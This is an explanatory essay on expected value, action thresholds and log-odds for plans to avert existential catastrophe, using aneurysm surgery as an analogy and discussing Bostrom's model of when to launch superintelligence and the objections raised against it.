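# Acting on a plan that may well fail: expected value, uncertain odds and existential stakes

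## What is being decided, and what do the terms mean?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when one does not know what each option will lead to. Its best-known rule is to weight the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls one version of this rule, expected utility theory, the orthodox account of how people ought to choose. The rule raises few problems for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it raises many more when the action is an attempt to prevent human extinction and the people considering it think it will probably fail, or cannot tell how likely it is to work. Whether they should go ahead depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, most of which also arise in decisions about ordinary surgery.

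### The same operation, two different bets

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened stretch of the body's largest artery. If it bursts, the patient bleeds internally and needs surgery at once. Hultgren, Zommorodi and colleagues reviewed the charts of 283 patients admitted to hospitals in the Stockholm region with a burst aneurysm between 2009 and 2013 (*A Majority of Admitted Patients With Ruptured Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm*, 2016). Surgeons treated 212 of them, and 62% of those were alive thirty days later. The 71 who were not treated all died. The operation is worth having even though losing nearly four patients in ten is dreadful by the standards of planned surgery.

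Surgeons can also repair a small aneurysm before it bursts, which is far safer than operating afterwards. Hertzer (2017), in *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms*, reviews two trials that randomly assigned patients to early open surgery or regular ultrasound checks. In the British trial, 5.8% of patients died within thirty days of early surgery, compared with 2.1% in the American one. After an average of 4.6 years, 64% of both groups in the British trial were still alive. Survival was marginally higher with early surgery at eight years (53% against 45%), but the gap had narrowed by year twelve (36% against 33%). The American trial showed no clear benefit from early surgery. Small aneurysms seldom burst while doctors monitor them. Leone, Broda and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, report that 0.3% burst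 over a mean of 2.3 years.

So the operation with the worse record is the better bet, and the reason lies in the alternative. The baseline is what would happen without the plan, and a plan deserves credit only for the difference it makes to that. In the simplest case, with one good outcome of value $V$ and a plan that costs $C$:

$$\text{gain} = (p_{\text{with plan}} - p_{\text{baseline}}) \times V - C$$

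The bracket is about 0.62 minus 0 for the burst aneurysm and close to zero for the small one. The formula also implies an action threshold, the probability of success above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. A dire baseline lowers this threshold.

Baselines are harder to estimate than success rates, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the operation. The untreated patients in Stockholm were on average seven years older than the treated ones, so a raw comparison mixes the effect of surgery with the effect of age. That hardly matters here, since an untreated rupture is fatal anyway. Hultgren and colleagues point out that a hospital that operates on fewer patients tends to show better survival because it has picked the stronger ones. Randomly assigning patients to treatment avoids this problem. Humanity has no control group, so its baseline is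 always partly a judgement.

Another trial in Hertzer's review involved 404 patients who had large aneurysms and were too ill for open surgery. Doctors gave some of them a less invasive repair and only observed the rest. The repair cut the rate of aneurysm-related deaths by nearly half but didn't change the overall death rate, because these patients had other serious illnesses. Similarly, a plan that averts only one catastrophe could fail to improve humanity's overall prospects if another catastrophe followed.

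### Probability, expected value, expected utility

The 62% in Stockholm is a frequency in past cases. A plan that nobody has tried has no past cases, so its success probability here means the decider's degree of belief that it will achieve its aim if someone carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theorists often read probability as a degree of belief, although the mathematics works equally well with objective chances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), uses a related but stricter idea, which is roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the present evidence. In his example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in, even if it is empty.

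Some people object that they have no such number in their heads. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* answers with a gardener who has heard in the pub that deer are trampling gardens nearby. She can take her afternoon walk or stay home to guard her garden, which is worth ten walks to her. She does better to walk if the chance of deer is below 10%, and to stay if it is above. Even if she declines to estimate the chance, she will still either walk or stay, and if her choices are to be consistent, that choice places her on one side of 10%. To find her probability more precisely, we can ask whether she would rather win a million dollars if the deer come or if someone draws a red ball from an urn. The share of red balls at which she has no preference is her probability.

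Expected value is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if one takes action $A$. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives a plain instance in 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*: a rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50.

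Expected utility has the same form, but it replaces the quantity of the good (ducats, dollars) with a measure of how much that quantity is worth to the person choosing. The two can favor different choices when each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Bernoulli's case from 1738, a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, which is more than its price whoever buys it. Bernoulli thought it sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket and foolish for a pauper. A common model of this treats utility as the logarithm of wealth. Under that model, someone who owns 10,000 ducats would end up with either 1,000 or 21,000, a gamble worth only as much to him as a sure 4,583, which is less than he already has. For someone who owns a million, the same ticket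 is a small improvement.

Utilities must also measure how much better one outcome is than another, not only rank them. In the encyclopedia's umbrella example, the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. For human extinction, people dispute how large the differences in utility are.

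When each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last, expected value and expected utility lead to the same choice. 80,000 Hours values lives this way, so it prefers a 50% chance of saving 100 people to saving ten for certain. It considers each extra dollar less valuable than the last, because ten billion dollars is much harder to give away well than one million.

### Existential catastrophe

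An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of the definition covers outcomes that leave people alive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists some that might be about as bad as extinction: a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. She also notes that extinction is eventually inevitable because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. One of her candidate definitions is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague, and either 50% or 90% would qualify.

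The definition does not settle how bad such an event would be, which is a moral question. If the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of future people, the loss is enormous. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Greaves points out that the implications are much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for. For those who accept that the loss is enormous, Bostrom proposes maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He presents it only as a rule of thumb. It amounts to an expected value calculation in which the difference in value between catastrophe and no catastrophe is far larger than any other.

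Two features of these catastrophes matter for the decision. They cannot be reversed, and there is no record of earlier cases to learn from.

When Dubost performed the first open repair of an abdominal aneurysm in 1951, he had no record to go on either, but a failure would have killed one patient, and later surgeons could have learned from it. Hertzer reports that the death rate for planned repairs at specialist centres fell from about 7% in 1963–1980 to 2% in 1991–2000. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* argues that trial and error with recurring disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars, has shaped our attitudes to risk. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. This also weakens one familiar defence of expected value, that whoever follows the rule repeatedly will come out ahead over time, because later gains cannot make up for the loss.

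People can only estimate whether an outcome is irreversible. Greaves observes that those living under a new world dictatorship could not be certain that it would last. But if it had a high chance of being permanent, preventing it would still reduce existential risk.

### Low, or poorly known

"I have low confidence in this plan" can mean that the plan has a small chance of working, or that the speaker doesn't know how likely it is to work.

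In Carlsmith's example of a small chance, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and drawing ball 1 saves a thousand people. The probability is 1%, and further thought won't change it. The gardener's odds of deer are uncertain. The rumour comes from an unreliable source and she has nothing to count, so 2% and 30% might both seem defensible to her. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that odds like the urn's easily become uncertain in practice. In a real emergency one would doubt whether the 1% was right, whereas someone almost certain of saving one life must have a solid reason for thinking so.

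Existential risks come in both kinds. Extinction by an asteroid or a supervolcano within the next century is extremely unlikely, a judgement Bostrom bases on the statistics of past impacts, scientific models, and the hundreds of thousands of years humanity has already survived. He writes that no rigorous method gives a precise probability for the risks from advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence, and adds that a risk which is hard to quantify need not be negligible. Likewise, a plan's chance of averting such a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

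For a single choice that must be made now, a firm 10% chance and an even split between "no chance" and "20%" both count as 10% in the expected value calculation. The difference starts to matter when the decider can investigate before choosing, because an investigation might show that the uncertain chance is 0 or 20%, while the firm 10% would stay the same.

### Odds and log-odds

Probabilities near 0 or 1 are awkward to compare, and it often helps to convert them. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio (the natural logarithm here):

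$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 (0.0101) | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 (0.111) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 (1) | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 (9) | +2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 (99) | +4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 10% (2.40) is slightly longer than the step from 10% to 50% (2.20), though it covers nine percentage points rather than forty. Doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. It raises 1% to just under 2%, and 50% to 67%. Expected value is calculated from probabilities, so anyone who reasons in log-odds has to convert back before multiplying by the stakes.

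### Whose probability, and of what?

Discussions of existential risk are full of percentages that look alike and measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a certain catastrophe this century is 20%. Suppose that a plan, if people carry it out, would avert the catastrophe in 5% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. The plan then lowers the risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%. And suppose that a thousand people contribute to it equally. On average, the chance that one person's contribution tips the result is a thousandth of that point, or 1 in 100,000. (This is only an average. In a real project some contributors are indispensable and others change nothing.)

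Published estimates mostly concern the probability of the catastrophe. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, relying heavily on subjective judgement. An informal poll of experts gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100. For his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. None of these figures measures whether a given plan would work. When Carlsmith writes that a career spent on preventing a 1% existential risk can be worth it, the 1% is the probability of the catastrophe, and the chance that the career prevents it must be smaller.

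Bostrom's best-known calculation, by contrast, is about a change in the risk. Assuming 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, he finds that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The dispute over whether such a small change should count for so much is about fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny probability of a sufficiently great good is better. But a tiny personal share doesn't mean that the plan itself is unlikely to succeed. A contributor to the invented plan who hears "1 in 100,000" and calls the project hopeless has mistaken her own share for the plan's 5%. A colleague who hears "20%" and thinks he has a one-in-five chance of saving the world has made a much larger mistake in the other direction.

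## When is a plan that will probably fail still worth trying?

A group of people has a plan to avert a catastrophe. The plan is either sound, meaning that it will achieve its aim if they carry it out, or unsound. Compared with the baseline, carrying out a sound plan gains $G$ and carrying out an unsound one loses $L$. Doing nothing scores zero, because it is the baseline. If the group's success probability is $p$, the expected value of acting is

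$$EV = pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive whenever $pG$ exceeds $(1-p)L$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If success is worth 100 and trying the plan means losing 10 whether or not it works, then $G$ is 90, $L$ is 10, and the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. At a success probability of 8%, the expected value of acting is 7.2 − 9.2 = −2. At 12% it is 10.8 − 8.8 = +2, so the plan is worth trying even though it has an 88% chance of failing.

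Multiplying both $G$ and $L$ by a million leaves the threshold at 10%, because it depends only on their ratio. The group should act if its odds of success are better than $L$ to $G$, here 1 to 9. So using the formula requires judging only how many times larger the gain is than the loss, not the absolute value of humanity's future. The gardener of the previous section faces the same bet on a smaller scale. Her garden is worth ten walks, so if she guards it, she gains nine walks' worth if the deer come and loses one walk if they don't.

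Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* also works backwards from her choice to her values. Suppose she is confident that the chance of deer is 1%, but insists that walks and gardens are too different to compare. If she stays home and wants her choices to be consistent, she is treating the garden as worth more than a hundred walks. Likewise, anyone who tries a plan with a 1% chance of success is treating the gain from success as more than 99 times the loss from failure.

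### When failure does harm

If a failed plan wastes only the effort put into it, $L$ stays fixed while $G$ grows with the value of what the plan would save. With $L$ at 10, the threshold is 1% when $G$ is 990 and 0.01% when $G$ is 99,990, which is why existential stakes seem to justify very long shots. For the same reason, surgeons should operate on a burst aneurysm even when the odds are much worse than the 62% survival in Stockholm, because an untreated patient will die and so loses very little if the operation fails.

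Some plans can destroy the thing they are meant to save. Suppose that humanity would survive with probability $b$ without the plan, and that its surviving future is worth $V$. A sound plan makes survival certain, so it gains $(1-b)V$. An unsound plan has a probability $h$ of destroying a future that would otherwise have survived, so it loses $hbV$ on average. Leaving ordinary costs aside, the threshold becomes

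$$\frac{hb}{(1-b)+hb}$$

and $V$ has dropped out. Enlarging the future raises the gain and the loss together.

| Chance that an unsound plan is fatal ($h$) | Threshold if baseline survival is 50% | Threshold if baseline survival is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

When humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without the plan and failure is always fatal, the gain and the loss are equal, and the threshold is 50%. If humanity's prospects are better than that, the threshold for such a plan is higher because there is more to lose. The 80% column roughly matches the estimates, reported in the previous section, that total existential risk this century is as high as 20%. Someone who accepts those estimates and thinks that a plan has a one-in-ten chance of ending everything if it is unsound needs to be at least 29% confident in it for it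 to be worth trying. Appealing to the size of the future doesn't lower that figure, and it supports long shots only where failure is harmless or very nearly so.

### What else the effort could do

Doing nothing scores zero, but people and money that a plan doesn't use are seldom idle. If the best other use of them has an expected value of $A$, acting is the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{L+A}{G+L}$$

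With $G$ at 90, $L$ at 10 and $A$ at 5, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The plan with a 12% chance still beats doing nothing by 2 but falls short of the alternative by 3. If the 10 already includes what the money would have achieved elsewhere, $A$ must be zero to avoid counting it twice.

This changes the conclusion about harmless long shots too. Suppose the catastrophe is otherwise certain, and the same effort put into other work would give humanity a 2% chance of escaping it. Then $A$ is 2% of the value of the whole future, and the threshold can't fall below about 2% however valuable that future is. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance would be far better than doing nothing, but worse than the other work.

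### The objection that there is only one try

At a success probability of 12%, the plan's expected value is +2, but any single attempt ends at either +90 or, much more probably, −10. The average is a useful prediction only for someone who makes the bet many times. With independent attempts at these odds, the chance of being ahead overall is 12% after one attempt, about two thirds after a hundred, and about 97% after a thousand. According to the objection, a long-run average is the wrong guide for humanity, which won't get a thousand attempts at surviving this century.

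The standard reply is that the case for expected utility never depended on repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about a person's preferences among gambles. It has four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences don't run in circles.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
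- If she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that everything else stays the same.

If her preferences meet these conditions, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem applies to a choice she makes only once.

The last condition, known as independence, is the most important, and Carlsmith shows how violating it can lose you money. Suppose you would give up saving five people for certain in exchange for a coin flip that saves fifteen on heads and nobody on tails. Now consider a gamble on two flips, which saves fifteen people if both land heads and otherwise nobody. If you dislike this gamble because a 75% chance of failure feels too high, you will pay a dollar to swap it for a single flip that saves five on heads and nobody on tails.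 But if that flip lands heads, you can save five people for certain, and by your own preferences you will pay another dollar to risk them on a second flip that could save fifteen. You then face the same second flip as in the original gamble, but you are two dollars poorer.

Longer chains lead to very small probabilities. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a 50% chance of saving twice as many. After seven flips, she will be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so she should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

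None of this determines how much more she ought to value one outcome than another, because the theorem constructs her utilities from her preferences. If she thinks the thousandth life adds less than the first, she can refuse the 1% gamble and still satisfy every condition. She can also reject independence, for instance because she cares about how a gamble's outcomes are spread and not only about each outcome separately, but she then has to explain what she will do when someone offers her the dollar trades. If there is no limit to how good outcomes can be, the same chain of coin flips extends to absurdly small probabilities, which Carlsmith himself regards as a warning sign.

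His two other arguments concern the lives directly. In the urn from the previous section, drawing ball 1 out of a hundred saves a thousand people. If Bob is one of them, it makes no difference to him whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since they are equally likely to be drawn. So we can move his rescue to ball 2, Sally's to ball 3, and so on, until every ball saves ten people. Each move leaves the gamble as good as it was, and the result is a certain rescue of ten, which is plainly better than a certain rescue of one.

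Suppose instead that the thousand people are drowning. One option is certain to save one person, picked at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving everyone. The safe option gives each swimmer a 0.1% chance of living and the risky one gives each of them 1%, so all thousand would ask for the risky one. Some philosophers think the answer changes if the rescuer knows whom the safe option would save. Carlsmith replies that everyone in the water should then be willing to pay a great deal to keep the rescuer from finding out, and it is hard to believe that the rescuer's knowledge matters morally in this way.

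These arguments are persuasive about drowning swimmers. They assume that the value of each life doesn't depend on what happens to the others, which Carlsmith concedes makes the case unusually easy. That assumption fails for extinction. If the choice is between a 10% chance of saving all of humanity and the certain rescue of a random tenth of it, every person has the same 10% chance of living either way, so neither argument gives a reason to prefer one option. But the certain rescue leaves some 800 million people who can have descendants, while the gamble has a 90% chance of leaving nobody. Anyone who cares about future generations has a strong reason to choose the certain rescue. So it can be reasonable to accept probable failure once, but the decision to try an existential plan still depends on what survives if it fails.

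### Launching superintelligence as a go/no-go decision

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to the question of whether to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people, when doing so might kill everyone. Bostrom compares the choice to the one facing a patient with advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of the technology have done. Surgery might kill the patient today, but without it he faces a small daily risk of death that adds up. The disease stands for the ordinary causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people every day.

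His simplest model offers two options, launching at once or never. Without superintelligence, people now alive have on average about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch risk, the one-off chance that launching kills everybody, is $x$, then launching raises life expectancy when

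$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. In the terms used above, success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so the threshold for the success probability is 40/1,400, or just under 3%.

How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on the assumed gain. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. That limit rises back to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it.

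The 97% is just as sensitive to how people value distant years, and Bostrom later allows for the possibility that they care less about them. With a discount rate of 3% a year, his formulas make the long life worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary one about 18, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%. He also observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, so a 1,400-year life is probably not worth 35 times as much to them as a 40-year one. He borrows a correction for this from health economics, but applied to undiscounted years, it would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

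Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such odds, and he writes that his analysis implies no particular policy. In a forum reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he objected to calling a 97% risk "acceptable", because the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises. In his more elaborate models, the launch can wait for safety research and test results, and a short delay is often best.

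Some of those readers challenged the numbers. One argued that death is not the worst result of a failed launch, since a small group might use the technology to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the loss would be 1,440 years against a gain of 1,360, and the break-even risk would fall to 49%. Another reader asked who would get the long lives. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by less than a day, and practically no risk would be worth taking. A third complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He does consider that case and says the best launch date could then be much later. In the go/no-go model, a baseline of 200 years instead of 40 would lower the break-even risk to 86%.

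### Whose interests count?

All these calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom adopts this person-affecting standpoint openly and leaves the impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. The choice surprised people who knew his earlier papers, where the argument rests on the enormous number of possible future lives. He replied on the forum that he doesn't regard the standpoint as correct all things considered. He thinks it could be one component of a more complex view, and that working out what each component implies is useful.

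The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this restriction a "deniability clause" because it allows Bostrom to disown conclusions that politicians or the heads of AI companies may still act on. Haggstrom also thinks the model misrepresents living people. He cares about future generations, but the analysis considers concern only for people who already exist. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but the coin flip that Bostrom describes suggests it is right about the direction.

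Haggstrom's remaining objection is that a patient consents to his own operation, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everybody. Haggstrom asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Jan Kulveit similarly complained, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the surgery seems to go ahead on a planner's calculation whatever the patient wants. Bostrom replied that one can analyse a trade-off to inform a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a threshold derived from life expectancy doesn't apply to people who also want other things, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end.

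Oliver Habryka, another participant, argued that the choice of whose interests to count already determines the answer. If only the present generation counts, and only superintelligence can give it very long lives, then of course it should gamble almost everything. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he wrote, they would have staked humanity on far-fetched chances of immortality, and we would probably not be here. He was confident that nearly any politician would regard universal infertility as a terrible catastrophe, even if everyone already alive went on to live happily.

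Bostrom responded that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and often leave their successors with large debts. A reader who took his side cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the most straightforward way did not see extinction as uniquely bad. The two sides are partly addressing different claims. People can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any, but the go/no-go model assumes they don't care at all.

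One commenter showed the difference with a variation on the bet. Bostrom notes that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. So the model gives the same score to a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years and to a scheme that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. For anyone who cares at all about the future, the scheme is the better of the two because the survivors can have descendants, even though most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, and that the lottery produces extremely unequal outcomes. Both points could explain why the scheme seems worse than the gamble, but not why a 97% chance of leaving no descendants should be given no weight.

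Even modest concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. The same commenter reran one of Bostrom's timing models for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away.

If future generations outweigh everyone now alive, the personal years no longer matter and the earlier formula for fatal failures applies. Launching is then better than never launching only if it is more likely to succeed than humanity is to survive without it. With baseline survival at 80%, the highest tolerable launch risk is 20% rather than 97%. This assumes that a future without superintelligence would be as valuable as one with it. If it were worth only a tenth as much, the limit would rise to 92%, because never launching would lose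 most of humanity's potential. But people who give future generations this much weight have little reason to choose between now and never, since a future lasting millions of years loses very little by starting a few decades late. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that, from the impersonal standpoint, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes a premise of this calculation, that a failed launch would destroy the future. It argues that AI systems replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but wouldn't automatically be as bad as losing 10<sup>23</sup> future lives. On this view, the loss from failure shrinks back towards the years that living people would lose, and the tolerable risk rises again. This conclusion requires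 believing that whatever the AI systems did afterwards would be worth nearly as much as what people would have done.

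## How much does it matter whether the odds are 1, 5 or 20 percent?

Suppose a plan is worth acting on if its probability of success is above 0.5%, and three people estimate that probability at 1%, 5% and 20%. All three should go ahead, even though their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, because every estimate is above the threshold.

The odds may matter when a donor offers to pay for another year of work. The value of that year depends on its marginal effect, which is how much the extra work changes the probability of success. The effect may be zero for a plan with a 20% chance if its team has already done everything useful and the rest is luck, and large for a plan with a 1% chance if it lacks a single part that money can buy. The odds alone therefore don't show how valuable more effort would be, unless one assumes something about how effort affects the chance of success.

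### The logistic success curve

One such assumption is that each unit of effort adds the same amount to a plan's log-odds. The success probability then follows an S-shaped curve, called the logistic success curve. If $x$ stands for the log-odds,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{e^{-x}}{(1+e^{-x})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The last step holds because $1-p$ equals $e^{-x}/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope $p(1-p)$ is the marginal effect of a small push. It peaks at 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Larger pushes follow the same pattern, as the effect of doubling the odds shows:

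| Starting probability | Slope $p(1-p)$ | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 10% | 5 |
| 15% | 0.128 | 26% | 11 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 33% | 13 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 95% | 5 |

On this curve, a year of work that doubles the odds is worth more than thirteen times as much to someone who starts from 20% as to someone who starts from 1%. When $p$ is small, the slope is nearly equal to $p$, so anyone who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% is also unsure, by a factor of almost five, how much extra effort will achieve. In the middle of the curve, the slope is 0.21 at 30%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 again at 70%, so a donor would learn very little from a better estimate within that range.

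### When five times the chance is still almost nothing

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the curve to argue that some projects cannot be rescued. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a dialogue between two invented characters, Amber and Coral. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Coral, a security expert, has concluded that the company's head, Mr. Topaz, will never take seriously the risk of people tricking the drones. Amber begs her to advise him anyway, arguing that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

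Coral replies that Amber is counting in the wrong units. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might multiply the chance of success by five, which would cut those odds to 200,000 to 1 and raise the probability from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would lift a project from 15% to 47%, and Coral says it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to get a project from 15% to 30% or 80%. Topaz would need about seven fivefold improvements to get from one in a million to Amber's 10%.

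On the flat part of the curve, harmful changes also barely affect the odds. Coral remarks that if a competitor rushed Topaz into cutting his chances by a factor of ten, they would be 0.0% both before and after.

Coral's arithmetic is right, but her estimate of a million to one is hard to believe. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. The commenter also mentioned PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, although its founders had not foreseen the problem. Suppose Coral allows a 1% chance that she has misjudged Topaz and that his project has a 10% chance of success. The fivefold improvement in his odds would then raise that 10% to 36%. Weighted by the 1%, this adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the overall chance. That is about 600 times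 the gain in her own calculation, so nearly all the value of advising Topaz comes from the possibility that she is wrong about him.

Amber takes a cruder version of this approach. She proposes to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can win only in that case. Coral calls it madness to do this more than once, because the unlikely assumptions accumulate until the planner is reasoning about an imaginary world. She is right, but the calculation above gives only a 1% weight to the possibility that she is mistaken, rather than assuming it. A quarter of a percentage point may still be too little to justify the work if Coral could instead spend the time on a project with a 15% chance of success.

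### Where the curve comes from

Coral claims only that success probabilities "often" follow a logistic curve, and she gives no data. A reasonable argument supports the general shape. Suppose a project succeeds if its work clears a bar of quality, and nobody knows exactly how high the bar is. A small improvement is unlikely to change the outcome if the work is far below the bar's likely heights or is almost certainly good enough already. It matters much more if the work is in the range where the bar probably lies. If beliefs about the gap between the work and the bar follow a logistic distribution, each unit of quality adds the same amount to the log-odds.

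If those beliefs follow the more familiar normal distribution, the curve is also S-shaped and looks much the same in the middle, but it differs at the extremes. An improvement in quality that raises one project's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million would raise another's from 15% to 47% on the logistic curve, but only to 24% on the normal one. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which curve applies to a plan that nobody has tried. So it is fair to use the logistic curve for the rough claim that effort achieves most in the middle, but a precise figure for a project at one in a million depends mostly on the chosen formula.

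Some efforts don't follow a logistic curve, even roughly. If a cure is hidden in one of a hundred equally likely compounds, and each costs the same to test, every test adds one percentage point to the chance of finding it. If a team makes repeated independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of working, the first adds 5 points, the second adds 4.75, and later ones add less and less. In both cases, early effort raises the odds at least as much as later effort. Before dismissing a long shot because it lies at the bottom of a logistic curve, one should ask whether success depends on reaching a threshold or whether each attempt adds its own chance of success.

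### Should one maximise log-odds?

Log-odds measure distance along the curve and are useful near the extremes, though that does not make them the goal. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) notes that they stretch out the probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter more than subtraction suggests. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If its chance of surviving each one is 99%, it can expect to last about a hundred centuries, and if the chance is 99.9%, about a thousand. The two chances differ by less than one percentage point, but the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9.

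Maximising expected log-odds, however, is a bad way to make a single decision. Suppose that one plan has a known 10% chance of saving humanity. A rival plan's chance is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, depending on a fact that nobody knows yet. The first plan has log-odds of −2.20. The rival's expected log-odds are the average of −4.60 and −1.10, which is −2.85. Someone who maximises expected log-odds therefore picks the first plan, although the rival's average chance of success is 13%, three percentage points higher.

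The choice also depends on when, if ever, the unknown fact is discovered. If nobody will ever learn it, the rival plan has a 13% chance and log-odds of −1.90, so it is preferred. A maximiser of log-odds would then give something up to avoid learning the fact, because finding out would lower the expected score without changing anyone's chance of survival. Above 50% the error reverses. A known 90% chance now loses to an even chance of 75% or 99%, which has higher expected log-odds (2.85 against 2.20) but a mean probability of only 87%. Both errors come from weighing the stakes without first converting log-odds back to probabilities.

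Log-odds are still a sensible way to track progress. A pessimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% and an optimist who puts it at 20% can agree that a discovery has halved the odds of disaster, even though the pessimist's figure falls only to 98% and the optimist's falls to 11%. Log-odds are also useful for explaining why early work on a problem that looks hopeless may be worthwhile. A plan with a 0.1% chance of success needs ten doublings of its odds to reach about 51%. The first doubling adds only a tenth of a percentage point at the time, but if the other nine will follow, the final chance would be 34% without it.

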